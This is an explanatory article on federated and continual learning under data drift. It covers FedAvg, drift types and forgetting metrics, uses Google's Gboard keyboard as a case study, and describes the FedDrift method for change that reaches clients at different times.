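# Federated learning when data and tasks change over time

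## How federated learning works and where it assumes one fixed task

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many devices or organisations that hold it. Each of these *clients* trains a copy of the model on its own data and returns only the changes to the model. A *server*, run by whoever organises the training, combines these changes into an improved model and sends it out for another cycle, or *round*. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) proposed and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for phones, which hold messages and photographs that are useful for training but too private to collect.

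*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reported that by 2019 Google was using federated learning in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard. The paper distinguishes two settings. Cross-device learning runs on phones or sensors, in principle up to ten billion of them. Cross-silo learning joins two to about a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or insurers, that cannot share their records.

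Data of this kind changes over time as people pick up new words, a hospital replaces its scanners, or a manufacturer adds a product that the model must recognise. Yet the standard method assumes one prediction problem, chosen in advance, and data whose make-up stays the same. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning with New Knowledge*, describe current systems as assuming a "fixed and predetermined distribution of data and tasks". Gholizade, Ruffini and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Continual Learning*, a survey of 96 studies, also wrote that classical methods implicitly assume unchanging data.

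A model needs updating to stay current, but training it on new data tends to make it lose earlier abilities, often abruptly. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. *Continual learning* is the study of how to train on a sequence of data or tasks while keeping earlier abilities, and *federated continual learning* extends this to training across many clients. Gholizade and colleagues define federated continual learning by three requirements: raw data never leaves the client, the model learns new information without retraining from scratch, and it still performs well on earlier data and tasks.

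### One round of FedAvg

Suppose an engineer wants a model that sorts email into spam and genuine mail, and the emails sit with many separate firms. The engineer chooses a neural network and gives its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) random starting values. Federated averaging, or FedAvg, the standard method since 2016, then repeats these steps:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients. Phones usually qualify only while idle, charging and on free wi-fi.
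2. The server sends each chosen client the current weights and a training program.
3. Each client splits its examples into small batches and makes one or more passes over them. After every batch it moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the *loss*, a number measuring how wrong the predictions are.
4. Each client returns its new weights.
5. The server averages them, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples. The average is the new *global model*.

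Suppose three firms have 100, 300 and 600 labelled emails, and one weight in their shared model starts the round at 0.50. Training moves it to 0.90 at the smallest firm, 0.60 at the middle one and 0.40 at the largest. The server averages these values according to each firm's share of the emails: 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.51. Training at the smallest firm raised the weight by 0.40, but the shared weight rose by only 0.01.

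All this serves to minimise one quantity:

F(w) = Σ p_k F_k(w), summed over the clients k, with p_k = n_k / n

Here w is the model's weights, F_k(w) is the average loss over client k's n_k examples, and n is the total number of examples. If the average loss is 0.8 at the smallest firm, 0.5 at the middle one and 0.2 at the largest, F is 0.08 + 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.35.

If every client takes part and makes a single step using all its data, the average of the new weights exactly equals one ordinary step of gradient descent on F. FedAvg lets clients take many steps before they report back, which makes the match approximate but reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way. Avent and colleagues estimate that a typical cross-device run still uses 50 to 5,000 devices a round for 500 to 10,000 rounds, and takes one to ten days.

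Averaging neural networks does not always work. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. When the networks started from different random weights, their average was far worse than either one. When they started from the same random weights, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either one. This is why the server starts every round by sending all clients the same model, a requirement that causes problems when clients need to learn different things.

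### What the objective fixes before training starts

To write down F(w) at all, the engineer has to settle five things.

- **The input channel.** Someone decides which kind of data feeds training and by what route, for instance the text of messages arriving in one mail program. Other data on the same machine never enters the sum.
- **The set of answers.** The network's last layer has one output per answer. A spam filter with two outputs has nowhere to put a third.
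- **The loss.** This settles what counts as a mistake, and how bad a mistake it is.
- **Each client's distribution.** F_k is an average over client k's dataset, which the formula treats as given, along with the weight p_k.
- **The test set.** Engineers usually hold back part of the same data, or some of the same population of clients, so the test inherits all four choices above.

McMahan and colleagues were open about the fourth item. Their experiments use "a fixed set of K clients, each with a fixed local dataset". They listed datasets that change as people add and delete data among the practical problems of a real deployment, but treated them as out of scope. This simplification then became habitual in later work. *Federated Learning Challenges and Opportunities* (Ding, Tramel and colleagues, 2022), an outlook paper from Amazon's Alexa group, describes conventional systems as learning "a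 prespecified task using data collected from a fixed channel", and concludes that they generalise poorly where data and tasks vary. The paper draws on practical experience and does not test this claim experimentally, but the formula makes the reasoning easy to follow.

The objective F(w) does not depend on time. If the data change from month to month, each month t has its own objective, F_t(w) = Σ p_k,t F_k,t(w), and weights that minimise March's objective may not be good for April's. If the firms delete their March emails and train on April's, the loss has no term for March. Training will then change any weight if doing so lowers April's loss, including weights on which accuracy on March's emails depended. The model can therefore forget what it learned in March even when the optimiser works correctly.

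Engineers fixed the task in advance for good reason. The server's operator cannot inspect the raw data, so the examples have to be labelled without the operator seeing them. McMahan and colleagues therefore recommend problems where ordinary use supplies the labels. For example, the next word someone types is the label for next-word prediction, and a user who moves a message to the junk folder labels it as spam. But if firms later begin to receive a new kind of message that is neither spam nor ordinary mail, nobody at the server can read a few and notice the change.

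Privacy is another argument for a narrow task. Under Avent and colleagues' definition, clients send *focused* updates, which carry the minimum information needed for the learning task at hand. It would be much harder to claim that a system free to take on any task sends only the minimum.

Federated learning also fixes the task in advance because thousands of unattended machines must run the same program. A bad setting can ruin a model, so engineers often test on substitute data first, compare several variants and release the best one in stages. The app may also need changes before it stores the right data, and it keeps only a limited amount for a limited time. When a new problem appears on a client, the client therefore has no stored examples of it, no model output for it and no code to train on it. The engineer has to start again by defining another task.

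Each phone will probably take part only once in training a given model, so algorithms for phones cannot rely on a client keeping anything from one round to the next. Many continual learning methods need a client to store information from its earlier training, so they suit hospitals, which can keep such records, far better than phones.

The server only computes sums and means of the clients' updates, so engineers can add *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that reveals the sum of the updates but no single update, and *differential privacy*, which adds noise to hide any one contribution. Averaging also requires every client's network to have the same shape. If one firm adds a third answer, its last layer gains weights that the other firms' networks don't have, so there is nothing to average them with. Secure aggregation prevents the server from working out whose data changed. Because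 the method does not require the server to keep updates, there may be no record to go back to when something goes wrong.

Averaging also assumes that a single set of weights minimises every client's loss at the same time, which *Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) states formally. The assumption fails if the model is too small to fit every client's data, or if clients give different answers to the same input. The paper's example is a classifier of attractive faces where half the users like glasses and half do not, so no single model can satisfy everyone.

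Training on such clients still converges, but to a poor solution. Say one group holds 70% of the data and its loss has a slope of 3 with respect to some weight, while the other group holds 30% and has a slope of −7. The weighted sum is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0, so training stops, although the first group could still lower its loss by decreasing the weight and the second by increasing it. Sattler and colleagues considered groups of clients, but a single client whose answers change between March and April creates the same conflict between its data from the two months.

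### Four meanings of generalisation

A model generalises if it does well on data it was not trained on. In federated learning, generalisation can mean at least four things, and researchers have measured some of them much more than others.

The most familiar test of a federated model uses new examples from clients that took part in training. A second test uses clients that never took part. This second test matters a lot for phones, because most phones never take part in training. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues, 2021) separates the two with a three-way split. It holds out some clients entirely (20%, say), then holds out a similar share of the data at each remaining client. The drop in performance from training data to unseen data at the same clients is the *out-of-sample gap*. The further drop on the clients held out entirely is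 the *participation gap*.

CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which the researchers divided among artificial clients. The model scored 99.8% on its training data, 57.2% on new data from the same clients and 54.2% on new clients. On handwritten characters, with each real writer as a client, the scores were 91.8%, 86.3% and 85.4%. The participation gap, between the last two scores, was much smaller than the out-of-sample gap, between the first two, but it appeared in all six tasks. The participation gap also appeared in centralised training (59.7% falling to 55.4% on CIFAR-100), so it comes mainly from differences between clients and not from the averaging.

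Researchers often simulate clients by dividing a standard dataset so that each client gets an unusual mix of labels. When Yuan and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, the labels were more uneven across clients than in the real data, but the participation gap almost vanished. Real writers differ in handwriting, which a split by label does not reproduce. An experiment that uses such a split can therefore seem like a demanding test and still underestimate how hard it is to serve new clients.

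As Yuan and colleagues trained on more clients, accuracy on clients that took no part in training rose steadily. Spreading the same total amount of training data over more clients also helped. This is expected under their model, because all clients are drawn from one fixed population and the training data resembles it more closely as more of them join.

That explanation does not hold for performance on later data, because March emails from a thousand more firms contain no email from April. Recruiting more firms closes the participation gap, but it closes the gap between this month and next month only if a change has already reached some of the new firms.

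Doing well on *new tasks* is a separate goal. Wang and colleagues count anything the system has not encountered before as new knowledge, whether it appears in the inputs, the tasks, the model or the training algorithm. A classifier with a fixed list of answers has zero accuracy on any answer outside that list, however much data of the old kind it is trained on. A model that answers in free text has no such list, so experiments are needed to find out whether it avoids this limit.

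### How data drifts

Statisticians describe data by a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of seeing input x together with answer y. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a *concept* as this distribution at a given time. *Concept drift* has occurred between two times if the distributions at those times differ, and the time between them is the width of the drift. The joint distribution can be factorised as P(y | x) P(x) or P(x | y) P(y), and the usual forms of drift are changes in these factors.

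Data can change in three ways. In *virtual drift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the correct answer to any given input does not. This happens when a firm opens an office in Lisbon and starts to receive mail in Portuguese. In *label drift*, the frequencies of the answers change, as when spam rises from 20% to 60% of the mail. In *real drift*, the rule linking inputs to answers changes. If the firm decides that supplier newsletters, which it used to welcome, now count as spam, the same message has a new correct answer.

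These forms overlap more than their names suggest. Suppose a certain word occurs in 50% of spam and 5% of genuine mail, and these rates stay fixed. When spam makes up 20% of the mail, a message containing the word is spam with probability 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04), about 71%. When spam makes up 60%, the probability is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02), about 94%. A change in the share of spam therefore changes the best prediction for the same message, even though spam itself looks the same.

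The distinction determines what to do with old data. The old English emails are still correctly labelled after the move to Lisbon, so they are worth keeping, but the newsletter decision made some old labels wrong, and training on those harms the model. *FedDAA* (2025) criticises earlier federated methods for treating every drift as real drift and so discarding useful old data. The cases are hard to tell apart because, although a change in the inputs can be detected without labels, detecting real drift typically requires labelled data, and in federated learning the server has neither the inputs nor the labels.

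Drift also varies in pace and can be abrupt, gradual or incremental. In gradual drift, old and new concepts coexist while the new one takes over. In incremental drift, one concept changes continuously, with no clear before and after. With many clients, there can also be *staggered drift*, which reaches different clients at different times. The FedDrift method is designed to handle this.

Papers use *shift* and *drift* inconsistently. *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (Li, Fenoglio and colleagues, 2026) uses *shift* for a difference between clients and *drift* for a change over time. *Shift Happens* (2025) first uses *shift* for a sudden change and *drift* for a slow one, then uses *shift* for both. Avent and colleagues use *concept drift* for a difference between clients in which the same label has different inputs, such as parked cars that are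 under snow in some places and not in others. It is clearest to use *client data skew* for differences between clients at one moment and *concept drift* for change over time.

Skew and drift can occur together, and Li and colleagues handle the combination by no longer tying each model to one client. In each round, every client computes a short, noise-protected statistical profile of its current data, and the server builds that client's starting model from the models of clients that had similar profiles in the previous round. A firm whose mail now resembles another firm's therefore benefits from the other's earlier training. Across six benchmarks, the average gain over the best of ten rival methods reached 12 percentage points.

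The approach depends on someone having already seen the new distribution, and at test time it builds the profile from inputs alone. If the correct answer for some mail changed but the mail looked the same, the profile would be the same, and so would the model.

### Task-, domain- and class-incremental learning

Drift is a change in the data. Continual learning also concerns what the model must be able to answer after new data arrives. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) sorts these requirements into three settings, which Gholizade and colleagues still use in 2026. The 2022 paper's standard example splits handwritten digits into five pairs, and a network trains on one pair after another.

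In *task-incremental learning*, the model is given the task at test time. For example, given that an image shows a 2 or a 3, it must identify which. In *domain-incremental learning*, the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change, and the model is not given the task. It must classify a digit as odd or even without being given the pair the digit belongs to. In *class-incremental learning*, the set of possible answers grows and the model is again not given the task, so it must choose among all ten digits.

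Accuracy depends heavily on the setting, even with the same data and nearly the same network. van de Ven and colleagues trained on the five pairs of digits in sequence, with no protection against forgetting, and got 84.3% in the task-incremental setting, 60.1% in the domain-incremental one and 19.9% in the class-incremental one. Training on all the pairs at once gave above 98% in each setting. The 19.9% is what one would expect if the network could name only the last two digits it trained on, since they make up about a fifth of the test.

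Methods that protect earlier learning help more in some settings than others. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, raised the task-incremental score to 99.1% but left the class-incremental score at 20.6%. *Replay*, which mixes stored old examples into the new training, reached 88.8% in the class-incremental setting with 100 stored images per digit. The proposed explanation is that a network that never trains on a 1 and a 2 together has no chance to learn to tell them apart. Replay lets the network train on old and new digits together, which elastic weight consolidation does not.

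The strongest general remedy is to store old data, but federated systems try to avoid storing user data for long periods.

These experiments ran on one machine with small images, and the changes came in separate blocks. van de Ven and colleagues say that real change is messier, with gradual transitions, returning conditions and mixtures of the three settings. Gholizade and colleagues accordingly define federated continual learning in their survey to include streams with no marked boundaries between tasks. In an earlier survey, *Federated Continual Learning* (2025), Hamedi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji label each method by type of drift and by incremental setting. A method often has several labels, and most of the methods come from work on images.

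### Measuring accuracy and forgetting

The usual scores come from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. After each task the researcher tests the model on every task so far. Suppose that three tasks give these accuracies, in per cent:

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | | |
| Task 2 | 50 | 88 | |
| Task 3 | 30 | 60 | 86 |

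*Final average accuracy* is the mean of the last row: (30 + 60 + 86) / 3 = 58.7. *Average forgetting* is the mean drop from each earlier task's best past score to its final score. Task 1 fell from 90 to 30, a loss of 60 points, and task 2 fell from 88 to 60, a loss of 28, so average forgetting is 44. Task 3 is excluded because there has been no chance to forget it. *LoRA-Based Continual Learning with Constraints on Critical Parameter Changes* (2025) still defines both scores this way.

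The loss is measured from the best past score because learning a later task can improve accuracy on an earlier one. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a first task whose accuracy is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as the model learns four tasks in turn. The drop from the first score to the last is 0.2, but learning the second task had raised accuracy to 0.8, so the loss from the peak is 0.3.

Low forgetting alone doesn't show that a model learns new tasks well. A model frozen after task 1 would keep its accuracy of 90 on that task, and if it guessed among ten answers on the other two tasks, it would score 10 on each. Its average forgetting would be 0 and its final average accuracy 36.7. For this reason, Chaudhry and colleagues add a third score, *intransigence*. To calculate it for a new task, they take the accuracy of a reference model trained on all the data at once and subtract the tested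 model's accuracy just after it learns the task. If the reference model scored 91 on task 3 in the table, the intransigence there would be 5. They found that forgetting and intransigence usually trade off against each other.

All of these scores cover only tasks the model has already seen. Chaudhry and colleagues measure performance on past and present tasks "in the hope" that it indicates performance on future ones, and whether it does depends on the case. If the three tasks are January's, February's and March's mail, the model will be used on April's. The relevant test is to train through one month and score the model on the next, but the table's cells for those scores, just to the right of the diagonal, are empty.

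The two kinds of test can rank models differently. A rival model might end with scores of 84, 82 and 78 on the three months, an average of 81.3, but score 70 on April's mail, where the forgetful model scores 79. A firm that will never see January's mail again should use the forgetful model. The rival may be the better choice if January's kind of mail comes back every winter or is still arriving at other firms. Old data often remains relevant in federated learning because one client may still be receiving the kind of data that another no longer sees.

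Real drift makes the backward-looking score misleading as well as incomplete. After a firm reclassifies its newsletters, some answers in January's test set are wrong, so a model that has correctly adopted the new rule gets a lower score.

Testing on the next period's data is the natural choice for something like a deployed keyboard, but Ding and colleagues point out that this test can be biased when the current model decides which data to keep. A voice assistant, for example, may store only the recordings in which it detected its wake word, so the wake words it missed never reach next month's training or test data. The test then favours the model that collected the data, because a rival that catches the missed words gets no credit for them.

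## Gboard: a deployed keyboard model kept current by retraining

Gboard is Google's keyboard app for phones and had over a billion installations by 2018. Its language models suggest the next word, correct typing errors and turn a swipe across the keys into a word. What people type keeps changing, and Google mostly deals with this by training a new model to replace the old one.

### Tasks and plans in production

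*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google built for this. Engineers first name a *population* for one learning problem, such as next-word prediction in Gboard, and phones contact the server under that name. A population can have many *federated tasks*, which are specific computations such as training with a given learning rate or measuring a model's accuracy on data stored on phones. Continual learning researchers use "task" for the prediction problem itself, so what they call a new task would usually be a new population at Google.

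Software converts each federated task into a *plan*. One part of the plan tells the phone which computations to run, which stored examples to use and how many passes to make over them. The other part tells the server how to combine the results. A model then goes from idea to release as follows:

1. The engineer writes the model and the task, and tries them on substitute text such as Wikipedia articles.
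2. The server accepts the plan only if colleagues have reviewed the code, the tests pass in simulation, and the plan runs within safe limits on every software version it claims to support. Some phones run software many months older than the engineer's.
3. Eligible phones check in. The server invites about 130% of the number it needs, typically a few hundred, since 6% to 10% drop out and others are slow.
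4. The chosen phones train and the server averages their updates. Between training rounds, other phones may score the current model on examples held back from training.
5. The engineer releases the finished model to a sample of users and compares it with the current one in a live experiment.

An early next-word model for Gboard had about 1.4 million weights and trained for 3,000 rounds over five days, on 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. Its first suggestion was the right word 16.4% of the time, against 13.0% for an older model based on counts of short word sequences. It also did better in live experiments than a similar network that Google had trained on its servers with other data.

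### Replacing a model as it ages

The live experiment in step 5 tests the model on later data, since it measures what people do after training has ended. Its results can differ from scores collected during training. In *Applied Federated Learning*, Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018) trained a small model to decide when Gboard should offer a web search, using people's past clicks as labels. At one setting, the training scores implied that the share of suggestions people clicked would rise by 17.4%, but it rose by 14.5% in live use. At a stricter setting, the implied rise was 42.2% and the actual rise was 34.0%.

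Yang and colleagues suggest several causes for the gap. Training excluded phones with under 2 GB of memory, but the release did not, and phones with poor connections often failed to finish a training round. They also mention drift between training and release, but don't estimate how much of the gap it explains.

They then replaced the model twice, and the live gain in click rate rose from 14.5% to 25.6% and then 51.5%. The later models were trained for longer, on more people's data and with more input features, and the last also took the typed text as input. The improvement therefore can't be credited to fresher data alone.

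This kind of retraining can't learn from suggestions that the live filter hides, because users never get to click them. The voice assistant that stores only the wake words it detects has the same problem. Next-word prediction is less affected, since people type a word whether or not the keyboard suggested it.

Retraining also avoids much of the problem of forgetting. Phones keep examples only for a limited time, so each new model learns from fairly recent typing. But Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, also pretrain their models on public text, which stays on Google's servers and can be reused for the next model. Reusing this text partly replaces replay by preserving general knowledge of the language. A new model can still lose anything that appears only in private typing and that people have stopped typing for now,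 such as seasonal slang.

### Finding new words

Gboard's language models use a fixed list of words, the *vocabulary*, which did not include "COVID-19" or "Wordle" when those words came into use. Adding a word gives the model another possible prediction, so this is class-incremental learning. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes how Google finds the missing words.

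For Spanish, Google worked with the Real Academia Española, which oversees the language, to build a better dictionary. Engineers then retrained the main Spanish model on its earlier training data with the larger vocabulary, and used federated learning to retrain the models that depend on it. The share of typed words missing from the vocabulary fell by 7.3%. People also typed faster and changed fewer words after entering them.

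Many of the added words were not new, though. They included "dopamina" and verb forms common in Spain, such as "cuidáis". The case shows the value of a more complete word list, but gives little evidence of how quickly Google can follow a change in the language.

To find words that linguists have not listed, Google has to count what people type without reading it. An algorithm called LDP-TrieHH does this by building up common words one letter at a time. Suppose it has found that many unknown words begin with "CO". Phones in a new group then vote on the next letter. A phone whose user typed "COVID-19" votes for "COV", adds random noise to its vote, and reveals nothing further. The server drops rare beginnings and moves on to the next letter with another group, up to 15 letters.

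Each letter position needs about 500,000 users, and each user votes on at most one position, so a full run needs up to 7.5 million users. Google ran the algorithm several times with different users, asking each time only for words that earlier runs had missed. The words it found made up 16.8% of unknown words in English and 17.5% in Indonesian. Finding every unknown word would not be desirable, because they include typos, spellings like "cooool" and private strings such as usernames.

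Few languages have the millions of active Gboard users that this requires. Google has since replaced LDP-TrieHH with a system in which phones upload encrypted data that only pre-approved analyses on protected servers can process. By March 2025, the new system covered more than 900 languages, according to InfoQ (2025).

These systems detect a change and learn it in separate steps. Once the count shows that a word has become common, an engineer has to add it to the list and train a model that can predict it. The privacy protection hides anything that only a few people type, so a word must spread before it appears in the count.

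### Day phones and night phones

Some changes in the training data follow a daily cycle, because phones qualify for training mostly at night, when they are charging and idle. In one mainly US population, Bonawitz and colleagues saw four times as many phones taking part at the busiest hour as at the quietest.

The phones available by day also differ from those available at night. Yang and colleagues meant to train on users in the United States and Canada, but selected them by the phone's language and country setting. Many phones in India come set to US English, and these phones joined training when it was evening there and daytime in America. American phones that charge by day may be older, with worn batteries. The model's loss rose during the American day and fell at night. Bonawitz and colleagues had seen no harm from such differences in live experiments, though they expected this to vary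 between applications.

Eichner, Koren and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out how bad the problem could get. They divide each day into m blocks of n training steps and train for K days, for a total of T = Kmn steps. Within a block, examples come at random from that block's own distribution. If they came at random from the whole population instead, the error in excess of the best possible model would shrink in proportion to 1/√T. With daily blocks, no method that learns from one example at a time can guarantee that this error shrinks faster than 1/K, even with only two blocks.

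The ratio between the two is √(mn/K). An early Gboard model trained for about 1.2 million steps over four or five days. Assuming four days, that is 300,000 steps a day, and the ratio is √(300,000 / 4), or about 270. Extra steps within each day do not help, because although a model that suits both day and night users may exist, finding it can take many exchanges between the two groups, and four days allow only four. The ratio is a worst case, derived from a problem designed to be difficult. Gboard's training also averages many phones in parallel, which the theory does not cover.

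Eichner and colleagues propose using a separate model for each block of the day instead of a single model. Training still runs as a single process around the clock, and the server makes each block's model by averaging the weights from that block across all days. Each phone receives the model for the hours when it is usually available. On average across the blocks, these models match the guarantee that the best single model would have if the data were well mixed.

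The proof uses the limit that gradient descent puts on the total loss along a run, whatever order the examples come in. Within one block the examples are random, so an average over that block turns the limit into a guarantee for new examples of the same kind. The number of blocks does not affect the result. Google could keep a model for every hour, but it would have to store and distribute 24 of them.

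They tested the idea by training a simple classifier to label tweets as positive or negative, using 1.6 million tweets sorted into six four-hour blocks. They removed some tweets so that two-thirds were positive at midnight and one-third at noon. A single model's predictions kept shifting towards the balance of positive and negative tweets in the block it had just trained on. The separate models always did better, and matched or beat a model trained on shuffled data. Part of that advantage comes from the test's design, which made the hour of a tweet a strong clue to whether it was positive.

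In *Diurnal or Nocturnal?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2022) model the available phones as a mixture of a daytime and a night-time group whose proportions change gradually instead of switching at fixed hours. They found this closer to what happens in production systems. They train one network with several branches and use the time of day to help pick a branch for each client.

These remedies depend on the pattern repeating. The server should keep what it learned from the daytime phones because similar phones will return the next day. A method that treated each evening as permanent drift and discarded the older data would make the model worse.

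### Privacy as a limit on retraining

Averaging does not by itself keep typing private. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked the kind of next-word model that Gboard uses and recovered, with high accuracy, the words people had typed, and often the sentences. Differential privacy limits what such attacks can reveal. Under it, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny probability δ that this limit fails. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

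Gboard's version limits the size of each phone's update, and the server adds random noise to the sum. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reported more than thirty Gboard models trained this way, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at the lower end and about 880,000 at the upper end, where the formal guarantee is very weak. By 2025 every production Gboard model trained on user data had a guarantee of this kind.

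The cost rises when the same phone takes part again. Google tracks it with a quantity called ρ, which increases with ε and adds up across separate pieces of training. If the server adds fresh noise every round, with standard deviation σ times the largest permitted update, then a phone that takes part k times has used

ρ = k / (2σ²)

Eight rounds cause eight times as much privacy loss as one. To reduce the loss to that of a single round, the server would need to add √8 (about 2.8) times as much noise, which makes the model less accurate. Google's algorithm links the noise between rounds so that some of it cancels out. This reduces the privacy loss, especially when a phone's contributions are far apart, so Google limits how often each phone may take part.

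*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an English model that trained for 85 days with 6,500 phones a round, far more than the few hundred used in 2019. Each phone had to wait six days before joining again. By round 5,000, one phone could have taken part eight times, with as few as 561 rounds between two of those times.

These figures cover one training run. The production English model had a ρ of 0.641. If Google trained a replacement every three months with the same ρ, a phone that joined all four runs in a year would have a total ρ of 4 × 0.641 = 2.56. Google could retrain more often only by accepting a weaker total privacy guarantee, adding noise or finding more phones. The problem is worst for languages with few users, because each phone has to take part more often.

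### Synthetic text for several models

Text that contains no user data doesn't have this drawback, and engineers can reuse it for any model. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes how Google generates such text with large language models trained on public data. Google uses different prompts to have the models select web text on topics that people would discuss on their phones, turn articles into chats, and invent messages between family members.

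Before any training on users' phones, a small next-word model pretrained on this text was 22.8% more accurate than one pretrained on ordinary web text. The gain is relative, so an accuracy of 10% would rise to about 12.3%. After private federated training, the model was only slightly more accurate, though it reached its final accuracy faster. Xu and Zhang still regard federated training as critical before release.

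The synthetic text is more significant because it gets around the rule that one dataset serves one task. Google's Gemini model added typical grammar and typing mistakes to the same synthetic messages, producing pairs of incorrect and correct sentences. Those pairs train models for proofreading rather than next-word prediction. Engineers can also read the synthetic text when something goes wrong, which they cannot do with data on phones.

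Federated learning can also improve the synthetic text. Google trains a small language model on users' phones with differential privacy and uses it to score how closely synthetic messages resemble real typing. The messages that most resemble real typing then count for more when Google trains its proofreading model. Xu and Zhang call the small model a *buttress module*. Reusing the trained module for another purpose causes no further privacy loss, because differential privacy covers anything computed from a protected result.

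This only partly solves the problem. The engineer still has to define the new problem, make suitable examples and release a separate model. Synthetic text also reflects what the large model learned from public data and what developers think people type. A word that became popular after the large model's training will be missing from the synthetic text unless someone writes it into a prompt or a newer large model that has learned the word generates the text.

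### Training on protected servers

On 2 October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* introduced a system that Google already uses for Gboard and that moves training from phones to servers. Each phone now encrypts its training examples and uploads them once, instead of computing updates. The servers run the training inside *trusted execution environments*, areas of a processor that keep their contents hidden from the server's operator and can prove which program they are running.

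Before uploading data, a phone receives a policy listing the programs allowed to use the data and checks that the policy appears in a public log. A key service, also inside protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to those programs. Outsiders can read the programs and check that they add the promised noise. The guarantee still depends on the hardware, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that current versions of it have known security weaknesses.

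Raw data now leaves the phone. Many definitions of federated learning rule this out, including the one Gholizade and colleagues use. Google had prepared for the change in 2024, when Daly, Eichner and colleagues proposed defining the field by clients' control over their data and over the programs that may use it.

The new system reaches more phones. In 38 days of training a Japanese model the old way, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received work, and 6.5 million received some but could not finish it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. The mix of phones taking part in training also no longer changes with the time of day, because the server can use any upload at any hour.

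Controlling the order also reduces privacy loss. For the English model, the server had 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 per round, so it could run about 1,800 rounds before reusing any. Over 5,000 rounds, no phone's data needed to appear more than three times, compared with eight under the old system. The old system would have needed almost twice as much noise to reach the same ρ of 0.232.

In a live experiment with 3.5 million phones in each group, a model trained this way had a ρ of 0.215, a third of the production model's. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed Gboard's suggestions stayed about the same. Training took three weeks, compared with two months for the production model. Google can therefore replace an ageing model sooner, but each model still learns from a fixed set of data, which excludes uploads that arrive after training starts. The keys also expire, so if they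 last 30 days and collection takes six, the program has 24 days to finish.

Servers could eventually train larger models than phones can, though Google had not gone beyond 10 million weights. But engineers now have less freedom to change the task. Under the old system, an engineer could send phones a new plan that used the examples they had already stored. Uploaded data can be processed only by the programs in its policy, so an engineer who later wants to use it for something else has to publish a new program and collect the data again.

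## FedDrift: when change reaches clients at different times

Retraining one keyboard model for everyone works when people's typing changes at about the same time, or when new usage is compatible with the old. Staggered drift, which reaches some clients well before others, is harder. While the change spreads, clients following the old rule and clients following the new one may need opposite answers from the same model.

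Suppose ten firms share a spam filter and receive the same mix of mail, and four of them adopt a rule that reverses the right answer for every message. If the shared model's only input is the message, each answer it gives is right for either the six firms on the old rule or the four on the new one, so its average accuracy cannot exceed 60%, however much data it trains on. Two models, one for each rule, can reach 100% if every firm uses the right one. A single model that also received the firm's name could in principle learn both rules.

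Most changes reverse far less than this. If a share s of the clients has switched, and the two rules disagree on a share d of the inputs, the highest accuracy a single model can reach is

1 − d × min(s, 1 − s)

If the four firms only reclassify newsletters, and newsletters make up 20% of the mail, the ceiling is 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 92%. The ceiling is lowest when half the firms have switched and returns to 100% once all have. If some firms never switch, it stays below 100%.

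*Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a phone keyboard when "war" becomes the likely next word after "Ukraine". People hear the news at different times, so for a while the best suggestion differs from phone to phone.

Staggered drift is also hard to notice from the server. If the loss jumps by 0.5 at one firm out of ten, the average loss rises by only 0.05, which could easily be noise. According to *DriftGuard* (2026), standard federated continual learning methods assume that drift reaches all devices together, and they retrain every device whenever they detect it.

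### How FedDrift adds and merges models

Jothimurugesan and colleagues' method, FedDrift, keeps several global models and tries to have exactly one for each concept. It divides time into steps, such as months, each containing many training rounds. When new data arrives, the method works as follows:

1. The server sends all the current models to every client, and each client measures the loss of each model on its new data.
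2. Each client compares its lowest loss now with its lowest loss in the previous step. A rise of more than a threshold δ means that none of the existing models suits the new data.
3. A client that finds such a rise starts a new model and trains it alone. Every other client joins the group of the model with the lowest loss.
4. The server works out how far apart the models are, and merges those that are closer than δ.
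5. The clients in each group train their model with FedAvg. Each client uses all the data it stored during the steps when it belonged to that group.

The comparison in step 2 uses the best of all the models, so a client adds a model only for a concept that is new to the whole system. Suppose one firm starts to treat newsletters as spam in March and another does so in May. By May a model for the new rule already exists, and its loss on the second firm's mail is low, so the second firm joins that model and benefits from two months of the first firm's training.

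Step 3 isolates clients because the server cannot tell whether clients that drift in the same month have drifted to the same concept. One firm may have reclassified newsletters and another invoices, and a model trained on both firms' data would learn from contradictory labels. Separate models avoid this, but each has little training data, so the server needs a way to identify models that have learned the same concept.

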